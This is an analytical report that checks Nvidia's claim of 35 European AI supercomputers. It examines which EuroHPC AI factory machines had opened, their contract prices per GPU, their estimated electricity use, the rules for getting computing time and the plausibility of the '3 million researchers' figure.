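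HammerHAI has a firmer schedule, since EuroHPC JU expected delivery in the second quarter of 2026 and service by 31 December. HLRS's technical page, *NVIDIA GB200 NVL4 by HPE (HammerHAI)*, still describes installation and service in the future tense, although centres don't always update such pages promptly. In its programme for SC26, the big American supercomputing conference in mid-November, HLRS (2026) invited visitors to learn about HammerHAI as an AI factory but did not mention a newly opened machine. Neither page proves that HammerHAI was idle, but HLRS would have had good reason to advertise the machine at the conference if it had just started work.

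HammerHAI will open before it is complete, as HLRS doesn't expect one small section, with European chips, until 2027. According to the University of Stuttgart's *Contract signed for HammerHAI AI supercomputer*, the whole machine will start in temporary quarters and later move to HLRS III, a planned new data centre. The move will presumably interrupt service.

Mimer is the smallest of the five and the furthest behind of those with dates. The organisation behind it dropped the Mimer name on 24 August, according to NAISS's *Mimer AI Factory becomes Sweden AI Factory* (2026), which also promised a dedicated supercomputer "later in 2026". On 8 September, EuroHPC JU still wrote of the machine in the future tense. EuroHPC had promised only that installation would start in 2026, so it could keep that promise even if no users got access this year. At the pace of Arrhenius, which has the same host,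 Mimer would enter service in about February 2027.

Arrhenius and Mimer are easy to confuse because both have Nvidia GPUs and NAISS operates both at Linköping University. But HPE built Arrhenius for general science, while Bull is building Mimer for AI. Mimer also differs from the other four machines in its network, which uses switches from the Finnish company Nokia, according to the NAISS specification. The "ConnectX-8 networking" that Nvidia credited it with refers to the cards that link each server to the network.

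If only Barcelona was open in early December, 20 of the 125 training exaflops and 33 of the 241 inference exaflops that Nvidia attributed to the five machines were available then. HammerHAI would bring the training figure to 28, and the rest depends on IT4LIA.

### Upgrades and split machines

Nvidia named the Barcelona project among its "supercomputers", so an upgrade to an existing machine can count as one of the 35. By that rule LISA should count too, even though EuroHPC treats it as a section of Leonardo, a computer from 2022. LISA has 1,328 GPUs of its own, more than three times as many as Mimer, and Bull supplied it under a separate contract.

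The number of machines depends on what counts as a separate one, as three claims to be first show. Nvidia called the Barcelona project "the first EuroHPC AI-specific installation". EuroHPC JU describes LISA, whose contract is eight months older than Barcelona's, as the first EuroHPC section designed for AI from the ground up. HLRS describes HammerHAI as the first standalone AI supercomputer that EuroHPC bought under its AI factories initiative. All three can be right only if an installation, a section and a standalone machine are different things. Nvidia's wording slightly suggests that it did not consider LISA a separate installation, but it may have meant only the first under the AI factories programme. LISA is not known to be among the 35.

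Blue Swan raises the opposite problem because it is one project at two sites, Erlangen and the Leibniz centre in Garching, about 150 kilometres apart. GPUs training a large model exchange data constantly, and each exchange takes longer over that distance than within a building. The two halves will presumably work as separate clusters most of the time, under common management. Nvidia described them together, but they could also be counted as two sites. Barcelona's two rooms are a milder case because the centre connects them and they are on the same campus.

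Depending on these choices alone, a reader could count four machines in Nvidia's five examples, if they exclude upgrades and treat Blue Swan as one machine, or seven, if they count every location separately.

### Machines that were already running, or not yet ordered

The other doubtful cases concern timing. The table below includes JUPITER for comparison because it is the only machine besides Nvidia's five examples that the company is known to have counted.

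| Machine | Nvidia hardware | Stage on 22 June 2026 | Latest known stage | Among the 35? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Jülich, Germany | About 24,000 Hopper GPUs | In service | In service | Yes |
| Arrhenius, Linköping, Sweden | 1,528 Hopper GPUs | In service, before its inauguration | In service and inaugurated | Not known |
| DAEDALUS, Lavrio, Greece | Hopper GPUs | Running, not yet fully open | On the November TOP500 | Not known |
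| LISA, Bologna, Italy | 1,328 Hopper GPUs | Inaugurated, before its first users | On the November TOP500 | Not known |
| MeluXina-AI, Luxembourg | 1,008 Blackwell GPUs | Contract not yet announced | Contracted in July 2026 | Not known |
| Blue Lion, near Munich, Germany | Vera Rubin | In preparation | Due in 2027 | Not known |

There is a strong case for counting Arrhenius among the 35. HPE won the contract in July 2025 and the machine went into production in May 2026, both within the year before Nvidia's announcement. It also belongs to a national supercomputing centre, one of the three categories in the press release. Andy Grant, Nvidia's director of supercomputing for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, spoke at its inauguration, so the company evidently regards it as a showpiece. The only argument against including it is that it was no longer "in development" in June, but the same was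 true of JUPITER, which Nvidia included.

DAEDALUS fits the wording better. The Greek research network GRNET operates it, and HPE built it with the same kind of chip as JUPITER. It reached 85.69 petaflops on Linpack, which placed it 31st in the June TOP500. In the week of Nvidia's announcement, however, it was not yet fully available to European users. According to EuroHPC JU's *Two New EuroHPC Systems Join the TOP500* (2026), it would be "shortly".

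Blue Lion is much less far along. It will be at the Leibniz centre, like Blue Swan, but is a separate machine. Mujtaba describes it as a system with 144 GPUs per rack, ready for operation by 2027 and using Vera Rubin, the generation of Nvidia chips after Blackwell. Its computing hardware is very unlikely to have been on site in June, because Nvidia didn't expect the first Vera Rubin NVL4 systems until the fourth quarter of 2026. Mujtaba included Rubin among the platforms of the 35 machines, which would make Blue Lion an obvious candidate. But the press release mentions only Hopper and Blackwell, as the platforms behind "the majority" of the AI factory buildout, so the 35 could include Rubin machines, but the release doesn't establish that they do.

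MeluXina-AI may have been at too early a stage to count as "in development". EuroHPC announced the machine's contract a few weeks after the Hamburg conference, which was probably too late if Nvidia counted only signed orders. The machine could still be one of the 35 if Nvidia also counted tenders that it expected its partners to win or had already heard about.

The five machines described and the six in this table make 11 projects. A strict rule might count only new standalone machines that already had a known supplier and were not yet fully open on 22 June. Six of the 11 would pass: Blue Swan, IT4LIA, HammerHAI, Mimer, DAEDALUS and Blue Lion. A generous rule would count all 11, with Blue Swan and Barcelona counted twice, for a total of 13. Nvidia can't have used the strict rule, because its own examples include JUPITER and the Barcelona upgrade, which that rule excludes. Those examples put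 its rule closer to the generous one.

Nvidia probably did not count machines much older than JUPITER, however. EuroHPC has five older machines with Nvidia GPUs: Leonardo, MeluXina in Luxembourg, Karolina in Czechia, Vega in Slovenia and Deucalion in Portugal. All five use Ampere, the generation before Hopper, and Nvidia did not mention Ampere in the release.

### How small a supercomputer can be

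Even the generous rule leaves 22 of the 35 machines unexplained. Many of those may be small, since Nvidia did not set a minimum size and its third category, academic research institutions, could include small university clusters.

Two examples show how low the threshold might be. The Hasso Plattner Institute, a university institute for computer science in Potsdam, put an AI computer into operation on 2 December 2026. According to APA-OTS's *Hasso-Plattner-Institut nimmt neuen KI-Hochleistungsrechner in Betrieb* (2026) ("Hasso Plattner Institute puts new AI high-performance computer into operation"), the computer's core is one GB300 NVL72, a system with 72 GPUs. That is less than a fifth as many GPUs as Mimer has and about a hundredth as many as IT4LIA has. The Bulgarian supercomputer Discoverer, in Sofia, consists mainly of ordinary processors, but EuroHPC JU now also lists 32 Hopper GPUs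 in four Nvidia servers.

Neither machine is known to be among the 35. If additions of this size count, 23 countries is easy to reach, because almost any European country can afford a few dozen GPUs. The number would be much more impressive if the threshold were several hundred GPUs. It is equally uncertain whether larger German machines are included. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology put its supercomputer HoreKa 2 into operation by the beginning of October (KIT, 2026), but it does not appear in Nvidia's text.

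### What had arrived by the November TOP500

A place on the TOP500 list is some independent evidence that a machine has been delivered, because the machine must work to complete the Linpack test. It doesn't show whether the machine has users, as the case of DAEDALUS illustrated in June. A machine missing from the list may still be running, because taking part is voluntary and a centre that bought a computer for AI has little to gain from a test of FP64 arithmetic.

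The only EuroHPC systems to enter the ranking in 2026 were DAEDALUS and Arrhenius in June and LISA in November. *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), which EuroHPC JU published with the November list, lists LISA as the system appearing for the first time. All three have Hopper GPUs, so the new EuroHPC capacity that the ranking could confirm by November used Nvidia's previous generation of chips, while all five machines in the June press release have Blackwell chips.

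Most of the existing machines slipped slightly. On EuroHPC JU's rankings page, JUPITER stayed fifth, Leonardo went from 12th to 13th, and Arrhenius went from 42nd to 45th. Greece's DAEDALUS was 31st in June, and an unnamed machine of the same design, almost certainly DAEDALUS itself, is now 34th. Since Arrhenius and DAEDALUS each fell three places, only about three new or enlarged machines worldwide can have overtaken them in five months.

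This matches TOP500's announcement that the turnover of new systems had fallen to a "historic low". *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) reports the fewest new systems in the ranking's 33-year history and links this to the biggest cloud companies' demand for AI, which takes priority over traditional supercomputers. Europe can have a record number of machines in development while the ranking has a record low number of new arrivals, because EuroHPC signed most of its AI contracts only in 2026 and those machines will enter the ranking later, if at all.

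IT4LIA, HammerHAI and Mimer are all missing from EuroHPC's November page. Their size doesn't explain this, since Vega's GPU section ranks 464th with just 240 Ampere GPUs, and Mimer has 400 that are two generations newer. Their absence doesn't necessarily mean that they weren't operational. EuroHPC said that all its operational supercomputers were in the ranking, but it may not count these three as its supercomputers. It regularly says that it has procured 12, and the page lists exactly 12 (11 working machines and Alice Recoque) without the three AI computers, although EuroHPC signed their contracts and pays half the cost. For Mimer and HammerHAI, the hosts' own statements are better evidence of delay than the ranking is.

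Barcelona shows that an AI machine can open without showing up in the TOP500. The main GPU section of MareNostrum 5 ranked 16th in June, with 175.3 petaflops, and 18th in November, a month after the planned opening of the upgrade. A large increase in its score would have raised its rank. EuroHPC's page lists a section with GB200 chips, labelled "Next Generation Technology", but no GB300 system, so the entry may refer to an earlier, smaller addition rather than the upgrade.

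IT4LIA would be much easier to notice. Its FP64 peak of about 0.33 exaflops is low for its number of GPUs, but even at 60% of that peak on Linpack, it would beat MareNostrum 5's current score. If IT4LIA kept pace with the smaller machines, it would enter service in the period just before the next list, which is due in June 2027.

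## What the machines cost to buy and run

Four of the five machines in Nvidia's press release have published prices, which total about €504 million. EuroHPC pays half of that through the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, and the host countries and their partners pay the rest. The release gives no price for Blue Swan, the Bavarian project. These prices exclude electricity, which probably costs much less than the hardware over six years.

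### What a contract covers

EuroHPC describes every contract sum as the budget for the "acquisition, delivery, installation, and maintenance" of the system. TED, the EU's register of public tenders, gives more detail on the Swedish contract. According to its notice, *Acquisition, delivery, installation and hardware and software maintenance of MIMER Supercomputer* (2026), Bull must buy, deliver and assemble the components, install the hardware and software, and maintain both. The notice sets the duration at 72 months and gives the price without VAT, as does TED's Italian notice, *IT4LIA AI-Optimised Supercomputer* (2026). Neither notice mentions electricity, building work or the host's own staff.

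In *The Italian HPC and AI infrastructure for Science and Innovation*, a talk for the Italian host CINECA, Bassini (2025) put the cost of the whole IT4LIA project at €430 million, including about €300 million for capital spending. The contract for the machine was €290 million. The slides don't itemise the remaining €140 million or so, roughly a third of the project, but much of it is presumably for running costs, staff and user support.

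Countries can split the national half of the cost very unevenly, as they have in Barcelona. Fujitsu's *Fsas Technologies and Telefónica to Install the MareNostrum 5 Expansion* (2026) puts the contract at €128.79 million, so EuroHPC and the participating countries each pay about €64 million. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation says the national and Catalan governments are contributing €60 million, so Portugal and Türkiye must be paying only about €4 million between them.

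In both TED notices, the winning bid exactly equals the estimated value. EuroHPC probably set a budget and had bidders compete on what they could offer for it. If so, the price per GPU depends heavily on what else the buyer wanted for the money.

### Cost per GPU

The table shows each contract's price per GPU and per unit of advertised inference speed. For comparison, it includes Luxembourg's MeluXina-AI, whose price comes from EuroHPC JU (2026). Barcelona's GPU count is the estimate from its exaflop figures.

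| Machine | Contract | GPUs | Cost per GPU | Cost per inference exaflop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT4LIA | €290 million | over 8,000 | about €36,000 | €1.8 million |
| HammerHAI | €55 million | 860 | €64,000 | €3.7 million |
| Barcelona | €128.79 million | 1,650 to 2,000 | €64,000 to €78,000 | €3.9 million |
| Mimer | €29.76 million | 400 | €74,000 | €4.3 million |
| MeluXina-AI | €80 million | 1,008 | €79,000 | €4.0 million |

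The prices per GPU in the table are the price of a whole installation divided by its number of GPUs, not the price of a chip. By this measure, IT4LIA looks like a bargain, at most slightly more than half the price per GPU of any other machine. At the prices in the table, Blue Swan's 1,000 GPUs would cost between €36 million and €79 million.

All the contracts include storage, but the kind and amount differ. Mimer needs large-scale storage for sensitive data, such as medical records, and Barcelona gets a new high-performance file system. EuroHPC JU lists a section with Axelera AI's inference chips for HammerHAI, and IT4LIA has one too. Such a section adds to the price but not to the number of Nvidia GPUs, so it raises the average price per GPU, and more so for a small machine than a large one.

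Barcelona's contractors provide support only until July 2029, about three and a half years after the contract was announced, compared with six years for IT4LIA and Mimer. Barcelona's price per GPU would be even higher if it included the same length of service. Mimer's contract also covers more than maintenance. *Bull wins €30m contract for Sweden's Mimer AI factory* (Salivio, 2026) describes a five-year deal in which Bull supplies an AI platform with cloud-style access, trains staff and users, and helps develop applications. The six years in the official notice may include the time needed to build the machine.

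Order size matters too, because every contract has costs that hardly grow with the number of GPUs, such as design, project management and software setup. IT4LIA can spread these costs over twenty times as many GPUs as Mimer can. If the two differed only in order size, their prices would imply a fixed cost of about €16 million plus €34,000 per GPU. By that formula, HammerHAI should cost €46 million and MeluXina-AI €51 million. Their actual prices are €55 million and €80 million, so order size can't be the whole explanation.

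MeluXina-AI has two sites, which probably means duplicate equipment. Its tender opened in February 2026, four months after IT4LIA's, as a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, an essential part of AI chips, was developing. The shortage may have raised the price, but EuroHPC has not published a breakdown of the price. More competition doesn't explain why IT4LIA's price was low compared with Mimer's, since both tenders attracted five bids.

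### From the chip to the building

A GPU turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. The server's CPUs, memory and network cards also draw power. TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils GB200 NVL4 with two Grace CPUs and four Blackwell GPUs* reports Nvidia's estimate that a fully configured server draws just over 6 kilowatts, or about 1.5 kilowatts per GPU.

The figures for full racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, are higher. According to Dell's *PowerEdge XE8712*, a rack for this type of server holds up to 144 GPUs and can supply up to 264 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per GPU. HPE, which is building HammerHAI, offers the same maximum power for 136 GPUs, or 1.9 kilowatts each. These limits probably include some spare capacity. Supermicro gives an operating range of 125 to 135 kilowatts for a related product, the GB200 NVL72, which has 72 GPUs. That is 1.7 to 1.9 kilowatts per GPU, so the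 limits seem fairly close to real use.

Power reaches the rack as alternating current. Power supplies convert it to direct current at about 50 volts, losing a little as heat, and a metal bar at the back of the rack carries it to the servers. Pumps cool the chips by pushing liquid through metal plates that sit on them. The warm liquid flows to a cooling unit, which passes the heat to the building's separate water circuit. HPE's unit can remove 1.3 megawatts of heat, enough for four full racks.

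The building's circuit then releases the heat outdoors. In the hall of CINECA's Leonardo supercomputer, the water enters at 37°C and leaves at 47°C, according to a presentation published by Vertiv, a maker of cooling equipment. Water that warm can lose its heat to the outside air for most of the year without refrigeration, which would need much more electricity. The Leonardo hall has 8 megawatts of this cooling. IT4LIA would need about twice as much, so sharing Leonardo's supply wouldn't be enough.

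### An estimate for IT4LIA and for 800 exaflops

Nvidia did not publish power figures for the machines, but the server and rack data give a rough estimate. The table uses 8,200 GPUs for IT4LIA, which fits its advertised speed, and the 40,000 to 80,000 Blackwell GPUs needed for 800 AI exaflops at Nvidia's ratings with sparsity. Power per GPU comes from the manufacturers' data. The three percentages are assumptions that seem reasonable for a busy, liquid-cooled machine.

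| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per GPU, with its share of the server | 1.5 kW | 1.8 kW | 1.9 kW |
| Added for storage and other equipment | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Added for cooling and losses in the building | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Average load over the year | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| IT4LIA at full load | 14 MW | 17 MW | 20 MW |
| IT4LIA, yearly use | 87 GWh | 120 GWh | 155 GWh |
| 40,000 GPUs, yearly use | 0.42 TWh | 0.58 TWh | 0.75 TWh |
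| 80,000 GPUs, yearly use | 0.85 TWh | 1.17 TWh | 1.51 TWh |

In the middle case, 8,200 GPUs at 1.8 kilowatts each need 14.8 megawatts. Storage and other equipment bring the total to 15.5 megawatts, and the building's own power use raises it to 17. At an average load of 80%, the machine and its building use 13.6 megawatts, or about 120 gigawatt-hours a year.

The number of GPUs is a much bigger uncertainty than any of the percentages. If Nvidia's 800 exaflops were dense FP8, there would be 160,000 GPUs, using 2.3 TWh a year. At 20 petaflops per Blackwell GPU, including JUPITER's older chips raises the middle estimate only from 0.58 to about 0.64 TWh.

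These amounts are small by the industry's standards. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the electricity use of the world's data centres at 485 TWh in 2025 and about 950 TWh in 2030. Once they were all running, the systems behind the 800 exaflops would use 0.1 to 0.3% of the 2025 total, and IT4LIA alone would use about 0.025%. Data centres' consumption grew by 17% in 2025, or about 70 TWh. At that pace, the world adds as much demand every three to six days as Europe's 800 exaflops would in the middle case.

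A small share of world consumption can still be a large load at one site. IT4LIA needs a grid connection sized for its full power, not its yearly average. AI computers are also hard for a grid to supply. The IEA reports that the load in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half of the rated capacity within a second.

### Efficiency and the Green500

The Green500 ranks the TOP500 machines by energy efficiency, measured as speed on the Linpack test divided by power use. In TOP500's June 2026 table, the Greek machine DAEDALUS ranks 23rd for efficiency. It reached 85.69 petaflops at 1,395 kilowatts, which is 61.4 gigaflops per watt, or 61.4 billion FP64 calculations per joule. Leonardo, which has chips from the previous generation, reaches 32.2 gigaflops per watt. At that efficiency, DAEDALUS would need nearly 2,700 kilowatts for the same speed.

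The winner, KAIROS in Toulouse, reaches 73.3 gigaflops per watt with the same kind of chip as DAEDALUS, but is only about a thirtieth as fast. TOP500 notes that efficiency tends to fall slightly as systems grow, which gives small machines an advantage. JUPITER is efficient for its size, reaching 63.3 gigaflops per watt at nearly twelve times the speed of DAEDALUS.

Newer chips aren't necessarily more efficient by this measure. Nano4-b, a Taiwanese machine with Blackwell GPUs, reaches only 31.5 gigaflops per watt and ranks 91st, behind Leonardo. A Blackwell GPU is no faster at FP64 than the Hopper chips in DAEDALUS but uses more power. The machines in Nvidia's press release would probably rank equally low.

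Even for AI, IT4LIA is clearly more efficient than JUPITER only at FP4. At FP8 the two machines are about equally efficient, because their speeds roughly match and their power needs are similar. JUPITER used 15.8 megawatts in its Linpack test, and IT4LIA's GPU racks would need about 15. This comparison is a little unfair to IT4LIA because JUPITER's figure is a measurement, while IT4LIA's is an estimate based mainly on the power a rack can supply.

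Nano4-b's result suggests the estimate may be high. The machine needs at least 129 GPUs, each running at 40 teraflops, to reach its Linpack speed of 5.17 petaflops. It used 164 kilowatts, so each GPU and its share of the server used at most 1.3 kilowatts, less than the low case in the table. But Linpack doesn't use the low-precision circuits that AI relies on, so a training run could need more power.

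### Electricity prices

The cost of running a machine also depends on where it is. In *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories*, a study for the Brussels think tank CEPS, Kyosovska and Renda (2025) compared estimated energy prices at AI factory sites with those at selected data-centre hubs in the US and China, including Northern Virginia, Dallas and Ulanqab. They found comparable prices only at the Swedish sites and, "to some extent", the Finnish ones. Of the four machines with a known purchase price, only Mimer, the smallest, is in either country.

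The study covers the 13 AI factories announced before October 2025, but its list of price sources names only ten countries and omits France and Slovenia, which also host AI factories. The omission of France matters because its nuclear plants often make wholesale electricity cheaper there than in Germany. Most of the price data come from power exchanges, whose prices exclude the grid fees and possible taxes on a computing centre's bill.

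At an assumed price of €100 per megawatt-hour, IT4LIA's 120 GWh a year would cost €12 million, or €72 million over six years, a quarter of the machine's price. If electricity were €50 per megawatt-hour cheaper at another site, CINECA would save €36 million over those six years, or 12% of the contract. Mimer would save less than €2 million. Purchase prices per GPU vary by much more than this, so for machines of this size, a site with cheap electricity is useful but rarely decisive.

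An existing site can offset part of that saving because it already has a building, a grid connection and experienced staff. Nine of the 13 factories in the study are at sites that already have a EuroHPC supercomputer. Kyosovska and Renda concede that spreading the factories across Europe may be justified if it gives more people access to computing. They are more concerned about the planned gigafactories, which they think should be concentrated in a few energy-efficient zones and run on additional renewable power. A site with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would use about 1.5 TWh a year on the middle assumptions, so the same €50 difference would be worth over €70 million a year.

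## AI factories: who may use them and whose chips they run

Two Swedish projects centred on Linköping have nearly the same name. Sweden AI Factory, formerly Mimer, is public and part of the EU's programme. Kyosovska and Renda also list a "Swedish AI Factory", a joint company in which AstraZeneca, Ericsson, Saab and other firms work with Nvidia to train and run models for their own industries. Nvidia's meaning of "AI factory" covers both projects, but the EU's covers only the public one.

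The EU's AI factories also differ from ordinary supercomputing centres, more in whom they serve and how fast they decide on applications than in their hardware. A scientist who wants a lot of time on a EuroHPC machine waits four months for peer review, or six for the largest projects, according to EuroHPC JU's *High-Performance Computing* (2026). A startup that applies for a small amount through an AI factory can have an answer in two working days. The same computer often does both jobs, as JUPITER does, being a general scientific machine and the basis of an AI factory.

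### The network

EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update*, a set of slides from January 2026, lists the computer that each of the 19 factories uses or plans to use. They fall into four groups:

| Computer | Factories |
|---|---|
| General EuroHPC machine, existing or already on order | Jülich (JUPITER), Greece (DAEDALUS), France (Alice Recoque) |
| Upgrade of an existing machine | Barcelona |
| New machine, with an older one in the meantime | Italy, Finland, Luxembourg, Bulgaria, Slovenia |
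| New machine, with no interim one listed | Stuttgart, Sweden, Austria, Poznań, Kraków, Romania, Netherlands, Czechia, Lithuania, Galicia in Spain |

The plan therefore requires 15 new computers and one upgrade. When Nvidia made its announcement in June, EuroHPC had signed contracts for four of these 16, those in Barcelona, Stuttgart, Sweden and Italy. It signed for Luxembourg's in July and Finland's in August, which left ten without a contract. Several factories opened long before their new computers. The Italian one has served companies since April 2025 using the older Leonardo computer.

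The 13 antennas are a cheaper way to join, because their users share a factory's computer remotely. They also advise local companies and researchers. Some antennas may offer a little computing of their own for testing and adapting models, according to AIwire's *EuroHPC JU Selects AI Factory Antennas to Broaden AI Factories Initiative* (2025). EuroHPC says €2.6 billion has been raised for the factories and antennas combined.

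The January slides also describe the factories as a joint effort of 23 European countries, the same number that Nvidia used in June. Only 16 countries host factories, so EuroHPC must have counted partners too. The known partners (Portugal, Türkiye, Denmark, Estonia and Norway) bring the total to 21. The match could be a coincidence, but the best available explanation of Nvidia's figure is that it comes from the same count. If so, some of the 23 countries are included only because they share a machine with a neighbour. Denmark, Estonia and Norway are partners in the Finnish factory, whose computers have AMD chips.

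### How to get time on a machine

An applicant must first be based in an eligible country. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* list 44 countries and territories whose residents can apply for the EU's share of time on the older machines. These countries and territories include all EU members, as well as the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Israel and Tunisia.

Applicants next choose a call. Three are for industry only, and a fourth is for universities, research institutes, public authorities and companies with scientific or EU-funded projects. The sizes in the table come from IT4I's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation at the Czech national supercomputing centre. A GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour.

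| Call | Intended for | Size of award | Duration | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Newcomers | 5,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Small companies with some experience | 10,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Companies with large AI models | 50,000 to 2.4 million GPU-hours | 3 to 12 months | About 2 weeks after a cut-off date |
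| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Researchers, public bodies, companies | 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours | 6 months in 2025, now 12 | About 1 month after a cut-off date |

A node is one server, usually with four GPUs in these machines, so the awards for science correspond to roughly 80,000 to 360,000 GPU-hours.

A Playground award is enough to run two GPUs continuously for three months. The largest Fast Lane award is enough to run 23 GPUs for the same period, which is plenty for adapting an existing language model but not for training a large one from scratch. The largest Large Scale award covers about 270 GPUs for a year, which would take up two thirds of Mimer.

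For the two smaller calls, EuroHPC checks only that the applicant is eligible and the project is technically feasible, and it handles applications in the order they arrive. Reviewers evaluate Large Scale applications, which have two cut-off dates a month. Startups that have won certain awards from the EIC Accelerator, an EU funding scheme, skip the evaluation and get priority, according to EuroHPC slides posted by the ADR Association (2025), a European AI, data and robotics group.

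These calls cover only EuroHPC's share of each machine. EuroHPC and the host's consortium divide the time in proportion to what each has paid, which means half each for the new AI factory computers. For medium-sized general machines, such as Arrhenius in Sweden, the EU pays only 35%. The host country allocates its share under national rules. In Austria, for example, users apply through the Vienna computing centre's existing platform, according to Stoehr's *AIF User Journey*.

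A partner country effectively buys a fixed share of a supercomputer's computing power. Norway is paying €20.4 million towards LUMI-AI, the new Finnish machine, or about 5% of the price. Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026) says this share will give Norway more computing power than all of Olivia, the most powerful supercomputer in Norway.

Companies may get less than the programme's publicity suggests. According to June 2025 slides on the ADR Association's site, industrial innovation can use up to 30% of EuroHPC's share, which is 15% of a machine that EuroHPC and the host split equally. All the factories were still using general scientific computers then. EuroHPC describes the new machines as "primarily designed to serve startups and SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises). A 15% limit would make little sense for these machines, so EuroHPC has probably set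 a higher one or will have to. Hosts can also give companies some of their own half.

Computing time awarded through EuroHPC's calls is free for startups and other small companies working on AI, and for researchers. In return, users must acknowledge the computer in their publications, take part in events and submit a final report. Larger companies can pay for what they use, according to LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories*.

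Since October 2026, startups in Inception, Nvidia's programme for young AI companies, have also been able to use some of the Barcelona factory's services through Nvidia's own portal (Rojas, 2026, *Barcelona supercomputer opens AI tools to Spanish startups*). This brings the factory's users closer to Nvidia's products, though it doesn't give Nvidia a say in who gets computing time.

In *The European Union's AI Factories*, a study for the Berlin think tank interface, Lemke and Schneider (2025) argued that these rules suit researchers better than companies. A company can rent more GPUs from a commercial cloud provider within minutes and keep them for as long as it pays. A factory's award has a fixed size and lasts a year at most, after which the company has to apply again. Lemke and Schneider expected companies to use the factories mainly to build prototypes and adapt existing models. They also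 found that universities and research institutes dominated the consortia behind the first 13 factories, and that only three of the factories offered access to investors or other funding.

The objection is convincing for a company with a product on the market, since it can't shut down its chatbot when an award expires. It is weaker for a startup that needs 50,000 GPU-hours once. At an assumed market price of €2 to €3 per GPU-hour, that award is worth €100,000 to €150,000, and the startup gets a decision on its application within a week.

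### Who has used the machines

From December 2021, when its first machine opened to users, to January 2026, EuroHPC awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects, an average of about 62,000 per project. These figures cover every field of science as well as AI, and machines with and without GPUs. They apparently exclude time that host countries allocated themselves.

Demand exceeds supply. EuroHPC's head of infrastructure, Evangelos Floros, told reporters in August, "Right now, we have to reject some applications" (Marchandon, Reuters, *EU orders AI supercomputer from Bull as demand exceeds capacity*). He did not give a rejection rate. He expected the shortage to ease from late 2026 as new systems opened, but if Barcelona's was the only one open by early December, most of the relief will come in 2027.

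Some users are substantial AI developers. The French cloud company OVHcloud told Reuters that it had used JUPITER to complete the initial training of a foundation model, a general model that others can adapt. The Italian startup Domyn is also training a model on EuroHPC machines.

For most companies, the relationship is probably much looser. EuroHPC JU reported in April 2026 that the Swedish factory had supported more than 200 European companies in its first year, when it had no computer of its own. The support included training, advice and computing. Even with its new machine, Mimer, the factory couldn't give that many companies much computing time. Running nonstop, Mimer's 400 GPUs can supply 3.5 million GPU-hours a year, and EuroHPC controls half of that. If the 30% limit applied, EuroHPC's industrial calls would have about 530,000 GPU-hours a year, enough for 105 Playground awards or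 ten full Fast Lane awards.

### The 3 million researchers

Nvidia wrote in June that the 35 supercomputers were "equipping more than 3 million researchers". Hardly any of them can be users in the ordinary sense, because EuroHPC's 2,334 projects would have needed an average of nearly 1,300 members each to include them all.

Sweden has unusually clear figures on supercomputer users. NAISS, which runs the country's academic supercomputers, had more than 8,600 users at some 30 universities and research institutes in 2025. Sweden has about 10.6 million inhabitants and the EU about 450 million. If every EU country had as many users per inhabitant as Sweden, the total would be around 365,000, or an eighth of Nvidia's figure. That may be an overestimate, because Sweden does a lot of research for its size. Adding the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland would still leave the total well below Nvidia's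 figure.

The machines also don't have enough computing capacity for 3 million people. The table shows how much GPU time each person would get in a year if the GPUs ran nonstop and everyone had an equal share.

| Computing | People | GPU-hours per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| NAISS's half of Mimer | 8,600 NAISS users | about 200 |
| All of Mimer | 3 million | 1.2 |
| All of IT4LIA (8,200 GPUs) | 3 million | 24 |
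| All 800 AI exaflops (40,000 to 80,000 GPUs) | 3 million | about 120 to 230 |

NAISS's users would each get about eight days a year on a single GPU. IT4LIA, shared among 3 million people, would give each of them one day. The whole 800 exaflops would give them only five to ten days each, and much of that capacity may not be open to researchers.

A more realistic calculation divides the entire 800 exaflops into awards the size of the Playground award, the smallest that EuroHPC offers to companies. There would be 70,000 to 140,000 of these a year, and 21 to 43 researchers would have to share each one.

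The figure of 3 million is much more plausible as the number of researchers in these countries who could in principle apply, or who might one day use a model that someone else trained on one of the machines. Many more researchers will benefit from such models than will ever log in to a supercomputer. But "equipping" is a strong word for that, and Nvidia went further in its summary, saying that the infrastructure was already "accelerating the work" of these researchers.

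### Where the factories are

Most of the first 13 factories lie outside Europe's leading regions for AI. Kyosovska and Renda reached this conclusion by scoring regions on three measures: scientific publications on AI from 2021 to mid-2025, AI patents from 2021 to 2024, and venture capital invested in AI startups from 2021 to mid-2025. They scaled each measure from 0 to 100 and added the three scores. Inner London came first, followed by the Paris region, the Munich area, the region around Eindhoven, and Stockholm.

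Only three of the 13 factories are in the top 20 regions: the French one, south of Paris, and the two German ones, in Stuttgart and Jülich. Bulgaria, Greece and Slovenia each have a factory but no leading region. The match was somewhat better when Kyosovska and Renda instead scored regions on existing computing power and its energy efficiency, with eight factories in regions that did well. This is partly circular, because most of the sites already had a EuroHPC supercomputer, which raises a region's score.

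The index uses totals rather than amounts per inhabitant, which favours large regions, and it gives a patent count the same weight as venture capital for no particular reason. Its regions are also so large that Jülich, a small town, counts as a leading location because it belongs to the Cologne region.

Lemke and Schneider reached a more favourable result for the same 13 factories. On the EU's Regional Innovation Scoreboard, five are in "leading" regions, four in "strong" ones, and four in "moderate" or "emerging" ones. The two studies are compatible because the scoreboard measures all kinds of innovation and sorts regions into broad classes, so a region can be strong without being among Europe's top 20 in AI. Lemke and Schneider counted only two factories, the Paris and Barcelona ones, in or near a major centre of AI talent.

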